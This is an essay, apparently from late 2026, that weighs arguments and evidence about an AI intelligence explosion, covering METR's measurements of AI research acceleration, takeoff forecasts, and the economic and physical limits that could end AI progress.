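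Hanson's doubts about a local explosion go back to a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. He argued that most economic progress comes from many small innovations, each useful in a particular setting, and little from brilliant general insights. He thinks minds similarly owe most of their power to a large stock of specific knowledge and skills. A project with one clever idea would still need thousands of other improvements, which would be cheaper to buy or copy than to rediscover. Its rivals would also be copying its ideas.

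Yudkowsky answered that an ordinary company improves its products, but the brains of the people who design them stay much the same. An AI system could improve its own ability to make improvements, so each gain would help it find the next without any trade with the outside world. He also pointed to human evolution, arguing that humans didn't pull ahead of chimpanzees by exchanging innovations with them.

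In 2017 Yudkowsky added the example of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a simple, general method can overtake knowledge people have accumulated over centuries. It is some evidence, but Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate all the experience it needs. Today's language models are some evidence for both men's views, because developers train them with a fairly simple and general method, but on an enormous stock of specific human knowledge.

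So far, each company's lead has been small. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. This fits Hanson's view, but the estimate comes from a period when people still took ideas with them when they changed companies. Trammell points out that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found competitors, so improvements might spread more slowly once AI makes most of them.

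Hanson's argument is much stronger against one project pulling far ahead of the others than against a fast takeoff. If improvements spread quickly, the leading companies stay close together, but they could also all progress faster.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis, which he defines as the claim that self-improving AI will undergo sustained, accelerating growth in general intelligence until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. But he considers the required growth so extraordinary that people should think it unlikely without very strong evidence, and he finds the evidence from Chalmers and Bostrom weak. He doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible.

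Thorstad responds to Chalmers's example of Alan Turing by arguing that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but designed nothing comparable. He accepts Bostrom's suggestion that the first computer emulation of a human brain might be easy to improve initially, but says that new technologies normally improve quickly early on, and that this is no reason to expect quick gains to continue.

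It seems right to demand more evidence for a bigger claim. But Thorstad's standard applies to growth over many orders of magnitude, and a takeoff could be too fast for governments to handle well before growth reached that scale. AI researchers also don't regard a great acceleration as absurd. In a survey that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Expert opinion isn't the kind of evidence Thorstad is asking for, though.

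He has four more specific objections, and the estimates of *r* fully allow for only one of them.

| Thorstad's objection | Do the estimates of *r* allow for it? |
|---|---|
| Good ideas get harder to find | Yes, through the exponent β |
| A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process | Mostly not: they assume that AI does all the research and that compute for experiments doesn't run short |
| Resources and the laws of physics set limits | No: forecasts usually hold *r* constant, although it must eventually fall |
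| More computing power may bring much less than a proportionate gain in intelligence | No: they measure the efficiency of software |

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He adds that the difficulty is in the problem itself, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

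His main example from computing is the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014, but the same figures imply a high *r*, which favours an explosion. Chips kept improving at a steady pace despite this fall, so research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times over those 43 years. Dividing 21 by 4 gives an *r* of about 5.

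Ideas can therefore become much harder to find and still come fast enough to keep the feedback going. The figure of 5 is too high for a software explosion, because chip companies were adding equipment as well as staff, and Chan and colleagues note that *r* is lower when only labour grows. Still, the calculation shows that a steep fall in research productivity doesn't by itself mean the feedback will stop.

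The physical limits Thorstad describes mostly apply to hardware. The best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more tightly produces dangerous amounts of heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware will keep improving at its old pace. But a software explosion wouldn't need better chips, and would stop at the limits of software, which are unknown.

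Thorstad's last objection is the hardest to answer with the usual models. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. If this holds for intelligence in general, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

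Part of this depends on how one measures performance, since chess ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, which doubles every 131 days and so grows almost sevenfold a year, is a candidate. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute and algorithms together improve ten- to thirtyfold a year, so a tenfold increase in this combined quantity has gone with a time horizon roughly four to seven times as long. That is less than proportionate, as Thorstad expects, but far more than a linear gain. However, a system that can complete tasks seven times as long may not be seven times as intelligent.

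We still don't know how much computing it takes to produce systems that are better than the best people at almost everything. Superintelligence, unlike what Ord calls a labour explosion, depends on the answer, because the research eventually has to produce such systems.

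## What the measurements and forecasts of 2026 show

The growth models of takeoff use data from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026 AI systems were doing enough of it that companies and outside evaluators had begun to measure the feedback directly. They have measured how long a task AI can complete, how much of the research it does, and how fast new models are improving. The speed of improvement bears most directly on takeoff, but much of the best evidence about it is secret.

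### Time horizons

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. To do this, METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same ones.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. If that continued, the longest would be about 270 hours (seven working weeks) by November 2027 and about 2,700 hours (well over a year of full-time work) by November 2028.

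METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were becoming too easy for the models. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, had forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026. By March, METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she thought her forecast was much too low. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the old set had so few long tasks. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her January forecast, although the tasks had changed, so the comparison is an imperfect test of it.

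The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person completed, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

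A tenfold increase in an AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people two to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. This means some of the early growth was easier than it looks, but it can't explain the doublings since 2025.

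A bigger problem for forecasting takeoff is that METR's horizon covers tasks with checkable answers, which developers train models on heavily. METR also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research question seems closer to these tasks than to repairing a program. Epoch AI found a similar divide when it looked for accelerating progress, since the three measures on which progress had sped up mostly covered programming and mathematics.

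Even a perfect measurement of the horizon wouldn't settle how fast takeoff will be. A constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, which companies could produce by adding chips and staff at a steady rate. Feedback would shorten the doubling time by more than the extra chips and staff can explain. The new doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than the 131 days (4.3 months) that Tadepalli used in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the difference may not reflect faster progress.

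### How much of the research AI does

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A more informative figure is the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

If the 26% refers to hours in a fixed body of work, AI now does that part instantly, and the other 74% takes as long as before, then research goes at most 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps people with the rest. It could be smaller if AI has taken over the easiest work, or if the company now does things that were not worth a person's time. Five months of data also do not establish the shape of the curve. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in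 2027* that the writer Benjamin Todd has nevertheless extrapolated Anthropic's internal data. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers, according to *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). But GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days. People also still choose the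 research priorities and judge which results to follow up. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than such figures suggest.

In November, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compared an extrapolation of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work, using an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The extrapolation gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

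Part of that gap comes from comparing the companies' models with better ones. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, which are still very large. He discusses the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of real requests are impossible or too vague, no model can reach an 80% success rate, so a short internal horizon could reflect the requests as much as the model. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. Impossible tasks might explain some of that too, since they limit the success rate, though it would be odd for them to hide most of a rapid improvement.

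Other estimates concern how much more each researcher gets done. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that a researcher's total output had more than doubled. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which is questionable when AI writes most of it.

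In a survey that METR published in May, people estimated that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but three times as fast. METR's own staff estimated the smallest gains in value of any group. METR suspects that its staff were thinking of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More research contributes to the feedback loop only if it produces better models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to estimate how much AI was speeding up model improvement at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test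 scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

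The speedup was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that the company tunes its models less closely to the tests than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration is an error.

A single large advance could also look like acceleration. During this period Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models. According to Mowshowitz, a jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, but not those of its unreleased models. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted a jump together with a smaller change in rate, and found that progress was 1.63 times as fast after Mythos as before. On that reading progress still accelerated, but a forecaster who extrapolated the whole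 rise would be counting the jump as part of the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and thinks other causes probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

METR is independent and had unusual access, but outsiders can't properly check its assessment because only part of its argument is public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe where it had left something out. Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks.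 Readers would most want to see that part, because METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from speeding up further.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company reaches it when overall progress is twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August, Anthropic said publicly that it had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

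### How strong is the loop?

Doubling progress requires much more than doubling research labour. In November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculated how much labour METR's result implies.

Suppose training compute and better software each contributed half of the earlier progress, and compute keeps growing as before. To double the overall rate of progress, software has to improve three times as fast, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If software had contributed two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because METR's figure and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

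Cotra also assumes that research labour and experimental compute matter about equally and that σ is 1, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. The table uses her assumption, with software supplying half of the earlier progress.

| Research labour | Pace of software progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 |
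| 10,000 | 100 | 50.5 |

A software speedup of two to three times therefore needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises her estimate of the present gain to about tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every ordinary day, which would help more than nine extra colleagues.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain, but METR's survey gives a reason to be wary of such reports. The tenfold figure also depends heavily on the assumption that software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. If it were proportional to labour raised to the power of two-thirds, tripling progress would take only about 5.2 times as much labour.

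Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Naam disagrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), calculating that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and warns that people have repeatedly underestimated it.

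A loop sustains itself when each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce another of the same size. By Naam's figures, today's loop is a tenth to a fifth as strong as that. In the simplest model, at a fifth of the required strength, a 10% improvement leads to another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of 12.5%. At a tenth, the total is 11.1%. AI contributes usefully in both cases, but continued progress depends on companies spending more.

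That spending has to keep rising because each unit of progress costs more than the last, as the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also emphasise in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026). Suppose each unit costs twice as much as the one before, and AI makes research ten times cheaper. After a little over three more units, the cost per unit is back to its original level. To prevent this, AI has to keep making research cheaper at least as fast as progress makes it more expensive.

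Cotra accepts this point. In her model, a great deal of AI labour brings a modest speedup, and AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. If it stayed at tenfold, progress would gradually slow. But she thinks it is a reasonable default to expect AI to speed researchers up more and more as models improve. Naam estimates the strength of the loop from current data and sees no sign that it is about to become five to ten times stronger.

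Neither assumption is safe. Naam's data come from a period when people made most of the important decisions, and the loop could strengthen sharply if AI took those over. Anthropic's speedup may be due in large part to automating coding, which can happen only once. Now that AI writes over 80% of the code, further gains must increasingly come from the tasks that METR found AI bad at.

They could also both be right for a while. On Cotra's assumptions and with a fixed stock of chips, *r* would have to exceed 2 for software progress to keep accelerating after full automation, and the central estimates are below that. AI could then greatly speed up research as it took over more of the work, without the loop ever sustaining itself. But companies are adding chips, which makes acceleration easier. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an intelligence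 explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

### The forecasts

On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the contributors expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the contributor with the earliest forecast put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. The contributors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecasts depend largely on whether such estimates can be extrapolated.

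Patel changed his mind three days later. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

Patel's argument doesn't require today's models to be good at most jobs. In his replies to objections on 24 November, he says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He expects that a future system that was brilliant at AI research but not much else could make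 as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the systems at the end of that year would be as general as people.

Cindy Wu objects that choosing a good measure is most of the work. Developers have to turn a vague goal into something a model can pursue without gaming it, and they need data to do so. Patel replies that the data problem is itself AI research. A study he paid for, which compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, attributed more of the progress in pre-training to better data than to better designs. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This is a good answer for pre-training, but it is less convincing for abilities like judging a research proposal, where METR's results suggest that nobody has yet found a good enough measure.

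Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. His forecast is the slowest of these, but a 20% chance within little more than two years is still high enough to make a fast takeoff a serious possibility.

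Waiting to see whether superintelligence arrives is a slow way to tell which forecasters are right. If one forecaster gives it a 50% chance of arriving by some date and another gives it 20%, and it doesn't arrive, that favours the second forecast by a ratio of only 80 to 50. The pace of progress before that date should be more informative.

If the AI Futures Project is right, Anthropic's speedup should rise well above twofold during 2027 without a matching rise in the growth rate of its compute, and AI should begin to design tests and choose experiments that researchers find useful. If the speedup is still about twofold at the end of 2027, the acceleration will not have compounded, and Cotra's extrapolation will have failed too.

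Patel allows more time. He expects AI to match the best AI researchers by about 2028 while remaining poor at many ordinary jobs, and to become good at those jobs within another year or so. If AI transforms AI research but not those jobs, he will have been wrong about how far progress in one field spreads to others.

Erdil's median and Naam's calculation would both be more plausible if companies in 2028 still relied on people for a large share of their research, and if progress sped up only when the companies spent more. METR's horizon might keep doubling even then, so the companies' internal horizons would be a better test. If those rose from minutes to days at an 80% success rate, Naam's case would be much weaker.

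## Whether progress could end without anyone deciding to stop it

Harris's argument does not depend on whether Erdil or the AI Futures Project is right about the timing. "We just need to keep going", Harris told his audience. But AI could improve every year and still never become superintelligent, as in Chalmers's example of machines that never get more than 21% better.

### Gains that never add up to enough

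Suppose superintelligence is 25 points above today's AI on some scale. AI gains 10 points in the first year, then half as much each year as the year before. The running total is 10, 15, 17.5, then 18.75. Each gain covers half the remaining distance to 20, so the total never passes 20 and AI never reaches superintelligence, even though it improves every year. With a constant yearly gain, however small, the total would eventually reach 25.

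| Gain each year | First four gains | Total after 10 years | Reaches 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the previous year's | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | 19.98 | never |
| 10 divided by the number of the year | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 | 29.3 | in year 7 |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | in year 25 |
| Always 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | in year 250 |

The top two rows begin with the same two gains, and someone who had watched for only two years couldn't tell them apart.

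A limit prevents superintelligence only if it is low enough. If the first year's gain is 15 instead of 10 and each year's gain is still half the one before, total progress approaches 30, and AI passes 25 in the third year.

Recent progress looks most like the constant rows. According to Epoch AI (2026), the top score on its index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. But developers have paid more for each point, as the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $525 billion in five years and $276 trillion in ten. The ten-year figure is more than the whole world produces in a year, so growth in spending has to slow well before then.

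AI progress need not end if spending growth slows. Suppose that multiplying compute by a given amount always adds the same number of points, and that better software triples the value of each chip every year, which is within the range Bengio and colleagues give. If training compute also grows fivefold a year, the combined growth is 15-fold, which adds 14 points a year. If compute stopped growing and software kept its pace, AI would still gain a constant 5.7 points or so a year. The gains would fall towards zero only if software progress did too. Software progress is likely to slow somewhat, because researchers need compute for their experiments.

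Ord describes AI progress as a stack of S-curves, in which each way of scaling up starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens. Progress continues as long as a new curve begins before the last one has flattened. In February, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that nobody knew whether good new ideas for scaling would turn up, and that he expected "a bit of slowdown this year, though not necessarily much". METR's findings from the autumn point to faster progress instead, at least at Anthropic, but they don't show whether another curve will follow this one.

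### How much room physics leaves

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much further "effective compute" could grow. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware.

| What improves | Room left | With a more speculative technology |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² (a trillionfold) | |
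| Efficiency of chips | 200-fold with present methods, 10⁶ near the physical limit | more, with reversible computing |
| Number of chips | 10⁵, using solar power on Earth | a further 10⁹, using all the Sun's output |

The chip figure has the firmest basis. Erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so one joule can erase at most 3 × 10²⁰ bits. At roughly ten erasures per arithmetic operation, a perfect conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve about three-millionfold before conventional chips reach the limit. Reversible computing would avoid erasing bits and so might escape the limit.

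Forethought uses electricity supply to estimate how much the number of AI chips could grow. The chips were using 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of about 300,000-fold.

The software figure is much less certain. It starts with the 100,000-fold gap in learning efficiency between AI models and people, which depends on a guess, made before GPT-6 existed, at how much computation GPT-6 would need. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ for improving on the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is a blind search. The result ranges from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, and a trillion is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

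On Earth alone, the three combine to about 10²³. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that GPT-4 took 10⁵ to 10⁶ times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, a 2019 model that was barely coherent. So there is room for about two more leaps of that size from software alone, and about four if chips also improve and multiply. Nobody knows how many leaps it takes to reach superintelligence. Two seems like a lot given how limited GPT-2 was, but we can't be confident that it would be enough.

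The limits could also arrive fairly soon. Effective training compute has been growing at least tenfold a year, and at exactly tenfold, growth by a factor of 10²³ would take 23 years. AI will therefore level off eventually, perhaps within the lifetime of people now alive. Physics gives no reason to expect this to happen at or below the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a large data centre uses tens of millions of times as much.

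### Data, power and money

Practical limits come sooner. Forethought says that progress could slow long before any physical limit, because of diminishing returns or regulation, for example.

One difficulty is the number of chips needed. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a system of 400,000 to 500,000 chips planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas. The newer system has about 160 times the computing power, because each chip is about eight times as powerful and there are about 19 times as many. Another 160-fold increase over the next four years, with the same improvement per chip, would take more than eight million chips in one system.

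Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and building a $10 billion to $30 billion one with its own power plant takes two to three.

Leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the chip industry has increased its output by taking a larger share of that output. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the three companies' compute grew fourfold a year, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's total.

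Data may run short as well. A Stanford panel of 12 experts concluded in November that scaling is running out of new, high-quality data and that compute for the leading models costs too much, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford AI100 report*. The panel expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress might be improvement in data quality. If so, a shortage of good data would slow that progress too, unless models can generate their own data, as they already do in mathematics and programming.

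Progress could also stall for lack of money. The Stanford panel writes that AI "is not yet paying its way", and Hoffman (2026), in *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips*, describes growing fear and exasperation among the lenders who finance the boom. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic, finding that investment, data, hardware and energy can all keep growing exponentially until 2030, but it names a change in investors' mood as one of the most credible reasons they might not.

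A crash could certainly interrupt AI progress, but progress would end only if the next step stayed too expensive forever. Suppose the next step costs 100 times what anyone will pay. If better methods cut the cost to a third each year, someone will pay for it in a little over four years. If the cost falls by only 10% a year, it will take about 44 years. In both cases the step is only delayed, unless the cost stops falling before then.

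Progress in a technology can end without anyone deciding to stop it. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, when its operators retired it. Nobody decided that humanity should stop flying faster. Fuel bills were enormous, fares were high, and most passengers would not pay so much to save a few hours. Bostrom's argument that a series of feasible steps will eventually be completed doesn't account for steps that are feasible, and even taken, but not worth repeating. AI progress could end the same way if each further gain in ability became less useful to customers. But a faster aeroplane only shortens the journey, while a more capable AI system can take on new kinds of work, including making the next system cheaper, so this outcome seems less likely for AI.

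### Whether there is a scale to climb

*It's not Intelligence*, a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, objects that Harris treats intelligence as a universal yardstick. It asks what machines would be getting "better at" if they kept improving and overtook us.

Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, developed this objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which most people could not do. Kelly also argued that engineering involves trade-offs and that no single mind can be the best at everything.

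The usual definition of superintelligence still works despite the first part of this argument, because one can compare a system with the best people in each domain separately, without adding up the results. The trade-offs matter more for a single network than for a data centre, which can run many specialised systems and send each task to the right one.

The domains where AI already surpasses the best people give some evidence about whether ability has a ceiling near the human level. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess programs kept improving for decades, so the best human player's level was not a ceiling. But some activities do have low ceilings. Any careful adult can avoid losing at noughts and crosses, and no machine can do better. If skills such as persuading a voter or predicting a war also left little room above the best people, more intelligence would not help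 much with them, and a machine could be unbeatable at science without greatly exceeding people in virtually everything. The world would still change enormously despite such a plateau.

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a more intelligent machine would soon run into the limits of its surroundings. He reasoned that intelligence always develops for particular problems in a particular environment, and that most human ability resides in civilisation's books, tools and institutions rather than in individual brains. He also pointed out that science already improves its own tools, and that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

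This is a reasonable argument against a fast takeoff, but it fails as an argument for a plateau, because linear progress (the third row of the table) still reaches 25 eventually. Chollet's comparison leaves open whether the number of researchers can keep growing, which matters because the linear progress he describes took exponentially more of them.

### Harder steps and fewer people

Bostrom allows that difficulty could stop progress if the work couldn't be divided into feasible steps, and he considers two versions of this idea. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that safety measures can make a complex system more dangerous, because each one adds new ways for the system to fail. Hiring more guards, for instance, raises the chance that one of them is working for the thieves. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software development had run into a complexity barrier.

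Modern AI is a poor example of such a barrier. Training finds a neural network's billions of weights by trial and error, so nobody has to write them out correctly. The network usually still works if some weights are slightly off, and developers can test it at every stage. The barrier might return in another form if people could no longer tell whether a very capable system was working properly, but that wouldn't prevent them from building it.

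A shortage of researchers is a more plausible way for steady progress to end. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the economist Charles Jones asked what happens if birth rates stay below the level that replaces the population. Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. In Jones's model, people produce ideas, and if the population shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, new ideas arrive more and more slowly and the total stock of ideas approaches a finite limit. Living standards then level off while the population shrinks towards zero.

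His equation is the one already used for software, d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β), with technology as *A* and the number of people as *L*. If *A* is now growing at a rate *g* and *L* shrinks at a rate *n*, then *A* can never exceed its present level multiplied by

(1 + β*g*/(λ*n*))^(1/β).

If a technology is now improving by 1% a year, the population is falling by 1% a year, λ = 1 and β = 3, then the limit is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59 times the technology's current level. People would keep having ideas for as long as there were people, but technology would never become more than 59% better than it is now. This is again the case in the top row of the table, and it requires no catastrophe or decision.

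If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *L* no longer depends on the number of people. It rises with *A*, because better software lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. The equation then has no ceiling, even when *r* is below 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. Jones himself mentions AI as a way to avoid the ceiling. But chips wear out. If there were too few people to replace them and machines couldn't do it, the workforce would shrink again, and with *r* below 1 the ceiling would return.

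Population decline is unlikely to make AI progress in particular level off, because it happens too slowly. A population that falls by 1% a year takes about 70 years to halve. AI already completes a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, so automation would have to stall for generations before a lack of people became the main obstacle.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

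Harris asked his audience to imagine how bad a disaster would have to be to stop progress "permanently, generation after generation". A much smaller disaster could stop it for a while. A nuclear war that destroyed every data centre and left people without computers for 50 years would be among the worst events in history, but if the survivors' grandchildren went back to building computers, it would only have postponed superintelligence.

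Bostrom makes the same distinction, and calls a breakdown that humanity can recover from "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". He thinks an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States would be unlikely to kill everyone. A disease that killed everyone it infected might also leave survivors if some groups quarantined themselves in time, even if 95% of the world's population died. He finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from.

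Past collapses provide little evidence about whether progress could end worldwide. According to the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, societies collapsed because they kept solving problems by adding officials, armies and infrastructure, until each addition used more resources than it brought in. The geographer Jared Diamond emphasised environmental damage such as deforestation and ruined soil. But as Bostrom notes, every collapse on record was local, and other societies carried on. After a global collapse, there would be no outsiders to take over.

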